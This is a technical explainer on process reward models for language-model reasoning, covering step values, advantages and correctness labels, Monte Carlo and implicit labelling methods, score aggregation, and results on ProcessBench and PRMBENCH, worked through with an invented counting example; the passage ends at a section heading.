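# Process reward models and step-level value estimates in language-model reasoning

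## What can a number attached to a reasoning step mean?

Large language models answer hard questions by writing out their reasoning before they give an answer. A process reward model (PRM) is a second model that reads this reasoning and scores each step. Developers use the scores to choose among several solutions to the same problem and to train the model that writes the solutions. An outcome reward model (ORM) scores only the finished solution. *A Comprehensive Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of PRMs from mathematics and code to robotics and software agents.

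A person who must judge one particular decision by a model might also want a number attached to a reasoning step. Researchers use "step score" for at least three quantities, and the number's meaning depends on which one it measures.

### How a model writes, and when the reward arrives

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one and adds it to the text. The model is therefore a *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next move. The *prefix* is the problem together with everything written so far. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system by rewarding results. The prefix is the state, the next token is the action, and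 the new state is the old prefix with that token added. Only the choice of token is random. Anyone who has the model can therefore restart it from an earlier prefix as often as they like, which few other reinforcement-learning settings allow.

Single tokens are too small to judge, so researchers group them into steps, using different rules. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Kazemnejad and colleagues split solutions at line breaks. For MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, they also split at punctuation, kept formulas whole, and tried to divide any piece longer than 100 characters at a logical break such as an equals sign. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) splits solutions at blank lines. For program code, *FunPRM* (2026) treats each function as a step. *Step-GRPO* (2026) uses a language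 model to divide long reasoning into coherent units of thought, calculation or reflection, and to label each as forward progress, verification or redundancy. The choice of where to split affects the scores, because a mistake and its correction get separate scores only if they are in different steps.

When the model has finished, a program compares its final answer with the known one and returns an *outcome reward* of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Tokens before the last one receive no reward. A thirty-step solution with one mistake can receive the same 0 as one that is wrong throughout, and a lucky guess receives the same 1 as a proof. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame is the credit assignment problem, and step scores are one way to address it.

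### Value, action value and advantage

The *value* of a prefix s, written V(s), is the average outcome reward that a stated policy earns if it carries on from s. When the reward is always 0 or 1, this average is a probability:

V(s) = 1 × P(correct | s) + 0 × P(wrong | s) = P(correct | s)

So V(s) is the probability that this policy, continuing from this prefix, ends with the right answer. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) arrives at the same quantity by considering a network trained to predict the final 0 or 1 from the prefix alone. The network's best possible prediction is this probability.

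The *action value* Q(s, a) is the average reward once the policy has taken step a at prefix s. A step does nothing except lengthen the text, so Q(s, a) equals the value of the longer prefix. V(s), in turn, is the average of Q(s, a) over all the steps the policy might take at s, weighted by how likely it is to take them. The *advantage* is the difference between the two:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

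The advantage of a step measures how much better the step is than the policy's average choice at that point. For written reasoning, this equals the value after the step minus the value before it. Over a finished solution, the intermediate values cancel, so the advantages sum to the final reward minus the value at the start.

In an example with invented success rates, a model must count the positive whole numbers below 100 that are divisible by 4 or by 6. It reaches the right answer, 32, in 25% of its attempts. In one attempt, its first step is a sound plan to add the 24 multiples of 4 to the 16 multiples of 6, then subtract the numbers counted twice. From here it would succeed 60% of the time. Its second step wrongly takes the numbers counted twice to be the 4 multiples of 24 instead of the 8 multiples of 12. The chance of success drops to 10%, because only a few continuations go back and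 correct the mistake. This attempt leaves the mistake in place and ends with 24 + 16 − 4 = 36.

| Step | Is it correct? | Chance of success before | Chance of success after (value) | Change (advantage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan the count | Yes | 0.25 | 0.60 | +0.35 |
| 2. Take multiples of 24 as the overlap | No | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| 3. Answer 36 | Sum is right, answer is wrong | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |

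The advantages add up to −0.25, which is the final reward of 0 minus the starting value of 0.25. The outcome reward alone doesn't show that the attempt began well. Training methods such as GRPO and RLOO, which don't learn values for intermediate prefixes, assign the same number to every token of an attempt, including those in the sound plan.

### Three quantities under one name

Correctness, value and advantage can all go by the name "step score", and they often disagree.

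Correctness depends on the text alone. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as an error if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. This is hard to apply to individual steps. In the last step of the example, the addition is right, but one of the numbers being added is wrong. Steps after an error inherit it, and their own correctness has no clear meaning, so the paper labels prefixes instead. A prefix that contains an error stays wrong however long it grows. The paper's model outputs the probability of an *error*, so a higher number is worse, the reverse of the usual scale. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) handles the same difficulty by using the position of the first wrong step.

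A step can be correct without helping to solve the problem, as when it only restates the question. A model that scores only correctness could therefore rate every step highly in a solution that makes no progress. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) distinguishes validity from redundancy and has a separate class for steps that are correct but make no progress. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most of the steps their models wrote on MATH problems hardly changed the chance of success. In one solution they print, a single step supplies the key idea, and the model always finishes correctly from there.

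*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two ways a step's value can differ from its correctness. A wrong step can get a high value because the policy corrects itself later, and a correct step can get a low value because the policy fails later. Value can also be low when there is no error. In the example, the value is 0.25 before the model has written anything, when the prefix contains only the problem.

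Papers disagree about whether a PRM estimates the correctness of a step or its value, meaning the chance of reaching a right final answer. Gadetsky and colleagues note in a footnote that some authors define PRMs as something like value functions, while they themselves mean the correctness of the step. Zhang and colleagues, of the Qwen team at Alibaba, want to use "PRM" for a judge of the current step and "value model" for a predictor of future success. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) had earlier defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, which is a value. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and *FunPRM* do the same. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a PRM as estimating whether a step is "useful or correct", but gives a formula only for correctness.

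Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue for the advantage. They reason that a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps on its way to an answer, so a score meant to raise final accuracy should reward progress rather than the mathematical quality of each step. Zhang and colleagues are concerned that flawed steps can still lead to a right final answer, so a score built from final answers will tend to pass them. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Setlur and colleagues want to improve search and training, while Zhang and colleagues want to locate mistakes. Judging whether a step is sound requires correctness, deciding whether to continue an attempt requires the value, and the advantage helps find where the attempt's chance of success changed.

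Several papers use a threshold to turn one quantity into another, and the meaning of the result then depends heavily on the threshold. One rule in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) subtracts the score at the end of the previous step from the score at the end of the current one, and judges the step correct or wrong using a cut-off tuned on a set of labelled errors. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) rejects the first step whose value falls below (1 − τ) times the value at the start of the attempt. In the running example, the starting value is 0.25, so τ = 0.5 puts the barrier at 0.125 and the step about multiples of 24 fails. With τ = 0.7 the barrier is 0.075 and the same step passes. A different second step that cut the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.20 would pass under either setting, even though it would remove two thirds of that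 chance, which is more than the plan had added.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) goes further and merges the two ideas by assuming that reasoning enters a wrong state when it can no longer yield the correct answer. Taken literally, this means the false claim about multiples of 24 does not put the reasoning in a wrong state, since one continuation in ten still reaches the correct answer. The wrong state would begin only with the answer 36. The assumption may work for building a reward, but it is a poor guide to where the mistake is.

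### The same text under a stronger policy

Suppose a stronger model continues from the same text, immediately after the false claim about multiples of 24, and that it goes back, notices the overlap and reaches 32 in 70% of its continuations. The value of the prefix is then 0.70 under the stronger model, compared with 0.10 under the weaker one, even though the text is the same and the claim is still false. Both values are correct because a value depends on both the text and the policy that continues it, so a reported value is incomplete unless the policy is also given.

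"Policy" here includes both the model and the inference method, which is how one draws answers from the model. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) defines the success probability of a partial solution under a particular language model and notes that it also depends on the inference method. A PRM's input includes neither, so given the example's text up to the false claim, it must return the same number whether the weaker or the stronger model will continue.

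The advantage shifts as well, in a way that matters for finding errors. Setlur and colleagues give the name "prover" to the policy that does the continuing, and one family of provers they study makes K attempts and keeps the best. If a perfect checker does the choosing, such a prover fails only when all K attempts fail, so a prefix from which one attempt succeeds with probability Q has the value

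1 − (1 − Q)^K

For a single attempt, the false claim in the example lowers the value from 0.60 to 0.10. With K = 4, the value falls from 0.97 to 0.34, a slightly larger drop. With K = 32, it falls from almost 1 to 0.97, so the error barely changes the value. Setlur and colleagues observe that advantages are near zero both for very strong provers, which succeed from right and wrong steps alike, and for very weak ones, which fail from both. A small advantage can therefore mean either that a step did no harm or that the policy was good enough to repair the harm, and this ambiguity grows as models improve.

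### Estimating a value by sampling

Computing the exact value would require a sum over every continuation the policy might write, which is infeasible. Researchers usually use a *Monte Carlo estimate* instead. They sample K continuations of the prefix from the policy, check each final answer and take the fraction that are correct. If five of eight continuations from the sound plan reach 32, the estimate is 0.625, while the true value is 0.60. The estimate is unbiased for the policy that does the sampling, so the errors average out over many repetitions.

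Any single estimate can still be well off. Each continuation is a coin toss that comes up 1 with probability p, where p is the true value, and the variance of one toss is p(1 − p). Averaging K independent tosses divides the variance by K, so the standard error, the typical size of the miss, is

√( p(1 − p) / K )

The error is largest at p = 0.5, where it is about 0.18 for K = 8, the number of continuations per step that both Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used. It is 0.125 for the 16 continuations used to produce the training data of Li and colleagues, and 0.03 for the 256 that Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled to obtain reference values. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations. With eight continuations and a true value of 0.5, the estimate falls below 0.375 or above 0.625 nearly three times in ten.

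Small samples also mislead when the true probability is near 0 or 1. After the false claim in the example, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that all eight continuations fail. The estimate is then 0, and substituting it for p in the formula gives a standard error of 0. This wrongly implies certainty, since each continuation still has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding.

Advantages are harder to estimate than values because each is the difference between two noisy estimates. With eight continuations sampled separately at each prefix, the drop of 0.50 at the false claim has a standard error of about 0.20, and the gain of 0.35 from the plan has one of about 0.23. The drop is distinguishable from noise, but the gain is only about 1.5 standard errors from zero. Distinguishing a change of 0.05 from zero by two standard errors, when both values are near 0.5, would require about 800 continuations at each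 prefix. Most steps change the chance of success very little, so eight continuations may reveal a serious error but cannot rank ordinary steps.

Researchers have tried to use samples more efficiently. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* adds continuations only while the confidence interval for the gap between value and barrier includes zero, and leaves a step unlabelled if the sampling budget runs out first. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) argues that a count over few continuations depends on chance. It weights continuations by their probability under the model and averages across several models that generate them. The resulting number may be more stable, but it is no longer the success rate of any one policy.

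The standard error measures only sampling error. It does not account for a mismatch between the policy that was sampled and the one whose decision is in question, or for continuations that count as successes despite reaching the right answer by bad reasoning. The method also needs a known correct answer to check the continuations against. When nobody has yet answered the question, the estimate has to come from a network that learned to predict step scores from earlier problems. This can be a PRM or the critic that PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains alongside the policy. Such a network produces its estimate in one pass. Its errors come from what it learned, and sampling again does not reduce them, so its calibration (whether an output of 0.6 corresponds to success six times in ten) needs a separate test.

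## How is a model trained to score steps?

A network that scores steps in one pass has to be trained on solutions whose steps are already labeled. The labels can come from people, sampled continuations or another language model, and their source largely determines whether the trained score measures correctness, value or advantage.

### From outcome verifiers to step labels

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a GPT-3 model briefly on GSM8K, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these marks. At test time they sampled 100 new solutions to each problem and returned the one the verifier ranked highest. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model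 that answered once.

"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" describes a verifier that makes a prediction after every token. Every token in a solution was labeled 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't, so the verifier learned to estimate how likely the model that wrote the solutions was to reach a correct answer from each prefix. The paper calls this a token-level value function. A version that scored only complete solutions learned faster at first, but it overfitted sooner and performed worse by the end of training.

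Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of outcome labels and step labels, again on GSM8K, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Annotators read a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. After cleaning, the dataset had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The researchers then used an ORM, trained on outcome labels, and a PRM, trained on step labels, to choose among 96 samples per problem. The final answer was wrong on 14.8% of problems with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM. Among chosen solutions with correct final answers, 4.4% of the ORM's and 3.5% of the PRM's contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% for majority voting.

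The difference between 4.4% and 3.5% is too small to show that either is better. The figures are 0.6% and 0.5% if an error counts only when both annotators marked it, and 8.3% and 6.5% if one annotator is enough. The ORM's predictions also matched the human step labels more often (85%) than the outcome labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a network to learn than working out the answer. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a correct result.

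*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) moved to the harder MATH problems and collected many more labels. Its dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 human judgements on the steps of 75,000 model-written solutions. For each of 500 test problems, several methods chose among 1,860 solutions. The PRM chose a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, the ORM for 72.4% and majority voting for 69.6%. The PRM and ORM were trained on different solutions, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. PRMs gain more on MATH than on GSM8K. *Math-Shepherd* suggests this is because GSM8K problems take fewer steps, so a single label at the end loses less information.

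### Reading a score and training it

Most PRMs are language models with a small change at the output. Developers place a marker after each step and read the score there. *OpenR* (2024), an open-source framework for reasoning with language models, trains the model to predict "+" or "-" as the token after the marker. Gadetsky and colleagues instead attach a small network that takes the model's internal state at the marker and outputs two numbers, for "correct" and "incorrect", which they convert into probabilities. A language model computes its state at each position from the earlier text alone, so one pass over a finished solution scores every step without using the steps that follow it.

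Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss. For a step with label y (1 or 0) and score r, the loss is

−[ y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r) ]

If the label is 1, a score of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a score of 0.1 costs 2.30. Suppose that among the prefixes the network can't tell apart, a fraction q have the label 1. The average loss over them is

−[ q log r + (1 − q) log(1 − r) ]

and its minimum lies at r = q. The best possible score is therefore the average label. Squared error, which Cobbe and colleagues used, has the same minimum. A score of 0.8 can mean that annotators would approve 80% of such prefixes or that 80% of continuations would succeed, depending on the labels.

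### Where the labels come from

From human labels, a model mostly learns whether a step is correct. In PRM800K, annotators rate each step good, neutral or bad. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* that annotation stops at the first error, so the data contain no judgements about later steps, including steps that correct the error. Annotation instructions can also combine correctness with the chance of future success. Uesato and colleagues counted a step as a major mistake if its content was wrong, or if nobody could reach the right solution without undoing it. Under this definition, a true statement that leads into a dead end is a major mistake.

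*Math-Shepherd* replaced annotators with Monte Carlo estimates. LLemma-7B, which the paper calls the completer, writes eight continuations from each step. The soft label is the fraction that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds. In the running example, five continuations from the sound plan succeed, so its soft label is 0.625 and its hard label is 1. Only one continuation from the false claim about multiples of 24 succeeds, so its soft label is 0.125, but its hard label is also 1.

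Soft labels teach the value under the completer, which need not be the model that wrote the solution. Hard labels teach something else. If each continuation succeeds with probability p, the average hard label over eight continuations is

1 − (1 − p)⁸

For the false claim, with p = 0.10, this is 0.57, so a perfectly trained network would score the step at 0.57 although the completer succeeds from there only one time in ten. The same formula gives the success rate of a policy that makes eight attempts and has a perfect checker choose the best, so hard labels produce the value under a much stronger policy than the completer. *Math-Shepherd* trained on hard labels for convenience, because two special tokens could represent them with no other change to the model.

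Sampling continuations after every step takes a lot of compute. OmegaPRM, a method by Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), reduces the amount of sampling by using a binary search to find the first error. In a wrong solution of 16 steps, the search first samples continuations after step 8. If any succeeds, the error presumably lies later, and the next test comes after step 12. If none succeeds, the next test comes after step 4. After four rounds, the search has found the first step after which every sampled continuation fails. OmegaPRM also stores the prefixes in a tree so it can reuse them.

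The search uses the same test as a hard label, so its result also reflects value. In the running example, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight continuations recovers from the false claim. If one does, the search passes over the real mistake and identifies a later step as the error.

A language model can also act as a judge that reads a solution and identifies its first wrong step. These labels reflect whether steps are correct, as far as the judge can tell, and don't require generating continuations. Formal tools check steps more strictly. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes FOVER, a project that gets step labels from the theorem provers Z3 and Isabelle. Those labels don't depend on a policy, but they are available only for reasoning that can be expressed in the prover's language.

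Some developers keep only the examples on which two sources of labels agree. Zhang and colleagues combined a judge's labels with Monte Carlo labels. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, did the same with a different Monte Carlo rule. They divided the estimated value after a step by the value before it and labeled the step positive if the ratio was at least 0.8. They sampled 32 to 128 continuations to estimate each value, using the most for problems the model rarely solved.

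The table applies these rules to the running example, using one possible draw of eight continuations per prefix. Two of the eight attempts made from the start succeed.

| Step | Human label | Successes | Soft label | Hard label | Ratio to value before | Ratio label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan the count | Correct | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 2. Take multiples of 24 as the overlap | Wrong | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
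| 3. Answer 36 | Wrong | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here the ratio catches an error that the hard label misses. A cut-off of 1, which requires each step to maintain the chance of success, performed worse in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Sampling noise is a likely reason. A step that leaves the true value unchanged has a measured ratio below 1 about half the time, so this cut-off would reject many harmless steps.

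Zhao and colleagues discard a whole solution if any of its ratio labels conflicts with the judge, which removes about 51% of their data. Filtering by agreement removes mislabelled steps, but it also removes cases in which correctness and value really differ, such as a wrong step that the policy often repairs. The network then has to score such cases without having trained on them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, mention two models that avoid this loss, BiRM and DuaShepherd, which have separate outputs for a step's correctness and its chance of leading to the right answer.

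### Scoring progress or rank

Other designs change what the network has to predict. Setlur and colleagues train process advantage verifiers, which predict how much a step changes the chance of success under the prover, a separate policy that continues the solution. They add this advantage, multiplied by a weight α, to the step's value under the policy being guided:

Q(policy) + α × A(prover)

Suppose two steps both leave the policy with a 60% chance of success. One repeats the question and leaves the prover's chance unchanged, while the other raises the prover's chance by 0.30. With α = 0.5, the steps score 0.60 and 0.75. Setlur and colleagues report that search with these scores was more than 8% more accurate than search with an ORM and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. The combined score is useful for choosing between steps, but a person can't tell from 0.75 alone how much is probability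 and how much is progress.

PQM, by Li and Li (2025), trains for order. A correct step should score above a wrong one, and a later correct step above an earlier one. The simplest ranking loss, which Zheng and colleagues give in their survey, sets the probability that step u is better than step v to

σ( f(u) − f(v) )

where f is the network's score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Adding 5 to both scores changes nothing. A loss of this kind can put the steps of a solution in the right order while leaving the individual scores without any meaning as probabilities.

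### Step rewards from outcome labels alone

Implicit PRMs, which Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced, need no step labels. They compare two language models, a fixed reference model π_ref and a copy π that continues to train. The reward for a complete solution y to problem x is

R(y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

where β is a constant that sets the scale. Training applies the cross-entropy loss to σ(R(y)), with the outcome of the solution as the label. The copy thus learns to give right solutions a higher probability than the reference does, and wrong solutions a lower one.

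The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. R(y) is therefore the sum of one term per step:

r_t = β log [ π(step t | prefix) / π_ref(step t | prefix) ]

If the trained copy assigns the false claim about multiples of 24 a quarter of the probability that the reference assigns it, the step's reward is β log(1/4), or about −1.39β.

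These terms have a connection to value. Let q_t be the sum of the rewards up to step t. Suppose the reference model finishes the solution many times from that point, and take the average of exp(R(y)/β) over its continuations. Each continuation z contributes its probability under the reference multiplied by the ratio for the whole text:

Σ π_ref(z | prefix) × [ π(prefix) / π_ref(prefix) ] × [ π(z | prefix) / π_ref(z | prefix) ]

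The reference probabilities of z cancel. The remaining probabilities π(z | prefix) sum to 1, which leaves only the ratio for the prefix. Taking logarithms gives

q_t = β log E_ref[ exp(R(y)/β) | prefix ]

q_t is a kind of value under the reference model, with extra weight on the highest-reward continuations. The step reward r_t = q_t − q_(t−1) is the change in this value, so it resembles an advantage.

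The derivation holds for any pair of models, even if the copy has learned nothing from training. It shows that the step rewards are consistent with R(y), but R(y) is itself a learned estimate of the outcome. *Linking Process to Outcome* criticises implicit PRMs on similar grounds, because the training doesn't specify how an individual step relates to the final result.

### Linking each step to the one before

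*Linking Process to Outcome* presents conditional reward modelling, which borrows the mathematics of survival. At each step the network predicts h(t), the probability that the reasoning goes wrong at step t given that it was sound until then. The probability that it is still sound after step t is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

and the reward for a step is log(1 − h(t)), so the rewards sum to log S at the end. For a solution with a right answer, training raises the final S. For one with a wrong answer, it lowers the final S and also raises the probability that the first failure falls at the labelled step.

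The paper trains all its scoring models on *Math-Shepherd*'s data and the same base models, so its comparison of designs is unusually well controlled. When the versions built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct chose among 128 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, the conditional model chose a right answer for 56.6% of problems, PQM for 55.8%, an ordinary PRM for 54.6%, an implicit PRM for 53.0% and an ORM for 49.2%. The first two differ by only four problems, and among the versions built on Llama 3.1 8B, PQM came out ahead when there were eight solutions per problem. There is therefore only weak evidence that any one of the four step-level designs is better than the others for choosing among finished solutions. The conditional model's lead was wider when the scores guided a step-by-step search.

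S(t) can only stay the same or fall, since each factor is at most 1. A solution that makes a mistake and later corrects it cannot regain its score. Gan and colleagues add a way back. Their network predicts for each step a break probability α, that a valid state becomes invalid, and a repair probability β, that an invalid state becomes valid again. If G is the probability that the reasoning is valid, each step updates it by

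G(new) = G(old) × (1 − α) + (1 − G(old)) × β

Suppose G is 0.95 after the plan in the running example, and the false claim has α = 0.9 and β = 0. Then G falls to 0.095. If the next step corrects the mistake, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.8, G rises to 0.81. Without the correction, G would be about 0.09. G describes the reasoning as it stands after each step, so a high final G doesn't imply that every earlier step was right.

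Because each state depends on the ones before it, an outcome label at the end can train the predictions for earlier steps. Gan and colleagues used a random 20% of PRM800K and a much larger set of solutions with only outcome labels. They compared their network with the PRM from Zhang and colleagues and report that it did 5.6% better on average when guiding a beam search, but only 2.1% better when its scores served as training rewards.

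### Writing a check before scoring

The PRMs described so far compute a score directly, whereas generative PRMs first write an assessment of the step. In *GenPRM*, the model analyses the step, writes a short program to test it, runs the program and reads the output. The score is the probability that the model then gives to the word "Yes". For the false claim in the running example, the program could count the numbers below 100 that are divisible by both 4 and 6. It would return 8, but the number in the solution is 4.

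The training examples include written checks by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model that also served as the judge in the agreement filter. Under this filter, a step is labeled positive only if QwQ-32B rates it correct and the step doesn't reduce the estimated chance of success by more than a fifth.

The written check varies between attempts, so Zhao and colleagues can sample several and average the scores. They measured the benefit on ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. Its score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model that answered "Yes" or "No" immediately scored 60.0. One trained on the same data to write a check before answering scored 75.2, and averaging eight checks raised this to 80.5. Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the written reasoning and a smaller part to running code. The model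 has to write a passage of text for every step, and averaging eight checks means writing eight passages per step.

*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses written checks to train a PRM with fewer step labels. Its model, ThinkPRM, starts from a language model that already produces long reasoning and trains on only 1% of the step labels in PRM800K. It outperformed conventional PRMs trained on the full dataset by 8% on a set of science questions and by 4.5% on a set of programming problems, both outside the mathematics it had trained on. A written check also gives a person more to examine than a score, although a model can write a plausible check that approves a wrong step.

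### Training without step labels or answers

Training an implicit PRM still requires knowing which final answers are right. Gadetsky and colleagues remove this requirement too. They take a solution, insert "+" after every step before a supposed first error and "-" after the error itself, and measure the probability that an ordinary language model assigns to these marks.

Suppose the model gives "+" a probability of 0.9 after step 1, 0.4 after step 2 and 0.3 after step 3. The first error is then most likely at step 2, with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The probability is 0.10 for step 1, 0.25 for step 3 and 0.11 for no error.

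The method goes further than asking a judge by scoring many solutions in one long text. Earlier solutions and their marks serve as examples for later ones, which makes the judgements more reliable. However, the model assigns a very high probability to a long run of identical labels even when they are wrong, so the method needs a correction. Reinforcement learning then trains a PRM to propose error positions that score well. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight processors, compared with 4.25 hours for a supervised PRM on the same solutions.

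The resulting model identified the first error in a solution up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same base model did when judging single solutions. Its scores are meant to measure correctness, but they are trained only on the base model's own judgments, so training does not penalize a mistake that the base model consistently accepts.

*A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) trains a PRM on labels derived from the routing in a separate mixture-of-experts model, meaning the choice of which few of its many sub-networks process each token. The PRM can then score text from models that have no such routing. To revise a solution, the method rescales the step scores relative to the lowest and highest in that solution, then regenerates everything from the lowest-scoring step onward. Even a solution without errors has a lowest-scoring step after this rescaling.

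### Turning step scores into one score

To choose among finished solutions, developers need a single score for each. *Math-Shepherd* takes the minimum over the steps. Conditional reward modelling takes the product of its step probabilities. A third option is to use the score at the last step. These rules can disagree, as with two invented solutions:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Minimum | Product | Last step |
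|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.9 |
| Solution B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.7 |

B ranks higher by the minimum, while A ranks higher by the product and by the last step. The right rule depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. If the scores are values, the last one already estimates the chance of a right answer. Multiplying values would penalise A for an earlier low value even though its later values recovered.

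The minimum has no such interpretation for values, but it is a cautious choice when a single error invalidates a solution. It also depends less on length than the product does. Ten steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.60, and thirty have a product of 0.21, so the product favours short solutions unless the steps in longer ones score high enough to compensate.

Developers can also combine scores with voting by adding up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer. If three solutions to the running example end in 36 with a score of 0.4 each, and one ends in 32 with a score of 0.9, the wrong answer, 36, gets the higher total, 1.2 to 0.9. In *Math-Shepherd*'s tests with the 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, adding votes raised accuracy on MATH from 47.0% to 48.1% and lowered it on GSM8K from 93.3% to 92.5%.

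## How often do step scores find the real error?

The most direct way to test a PRM is to run it on solutions in which people have already marked the mistakes. Most papers use ProcessBench, which a group led by Chujie Zheng released in 2024. It contains 3,400 model-written solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution or recorded that there was none.

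A PRM only scores steps, so to locate an error, testers choose a cut-off and take the first step that scores below it as the PRM's answer. If no step does, the answer is "none". The answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the annotators' answer. In the running example, the annotators would mark step 2, the false claim about multiples of 24. Suppose a PRM gives the three steps scores of 0.95, 0.57 and 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.5, its answer is step 3, which earns no credit even though the solution is flawed.

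Results on ProcessBench are F1 scores. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, define this F1 as the harmonic mean of two accuracies. If E is the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM picks the right step, and C is the share of flawless solutions that it passes, then

F1 = 2 × E × C / (E + C)

Suppose a PRM finds the first error in 40 of 100 flawed solutions and passes 90 of 100 flawless ones. Its F1 is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, 2 × 0.40 × 0.90 / 1.30, or 0.55, which is closer to the lower accuracy than their ordinary average of 0.65 is. A PRM that passes every solution has an F1 of 0. Papers usually multiply F1 by 100 and average it over the four problem sets.

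### Leading results

Developers have measured most of the leading PRMs themselves. In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported 73.5 for a PRM with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 for one with 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues' GenPRM-7B followed later that year with 80.5. In *GPRM* (2026), Zhang, Jiao and colleagues reported 75.8 for a model with 14 billion parameters and 74.3 for one with 4 billion. Both are much smaller than the 72-billion-parameter model and score below it.

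OpenAI's o1-mini, a general-purpose model released in 2024, did better than all of them. It had an F1 of 87.9 in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, with only a prompt to look for the first error. The general-purpose models in the *GPRM* comparison also date from 2024, so that comparison doesn't show how well current ones would do.

Speed is one reason to train PRMs anyway. On the same four processors, Ding and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 44 solutions per second, while a reasoning model of the same size scored one every two seconds.

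### Finer kinds of error

ProcessBench doesn't distinguish an arithmetic slip from a missing assumption, but *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) does, using 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels. The researchers took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o insert particular faults, including steps that contradict each other, rules applied outside the field where they hold, missing conditions, circular arguments and redundant steps. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged over 92% of the changes correct, so a few per cent of the labels may be wrong.

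People scored 83.8 on the benchmark's combined measure. The best general model, a version of Gemini 2.0, scored 68.8, and the best dedicated process reward model (PRM) scored 68.2. PRMs averaged only 50.5 on redundant steps, about the same as guessing, partly because many of them learn from labels that count a redundant but true step as correct. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues report 74.6 for their 14-billion-parameter model, but they trained it on artificially introduced errors and hard examples from PRM800K, so the test is unusually similar to its training data.

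Song and colleagues also found that many PRMs lean towards positive scores. ReasonEval-7B approved 95.5% of the correct steps but rejected only 21.2% of the wrong ones. The figures were 95.0% and 13.0% for RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B. GPT-4o leaned less strongly towards positive scores, at 82.9% and 58.2%.

Some models are exceptions and reject wrong steps more reliably than they approve correct ones. Skywork-7B rejected 79.7% of wrong steps but approved only 30.1% of correct ones. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, found the same pattern in GenPRM-7B. The test procedure also seems to affect the scores, since they give GenPRM-7B a combined score of 50.5 and Zhang, Jiao and colleagues give it 67.4.

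### The Qwen team's comparison of labels

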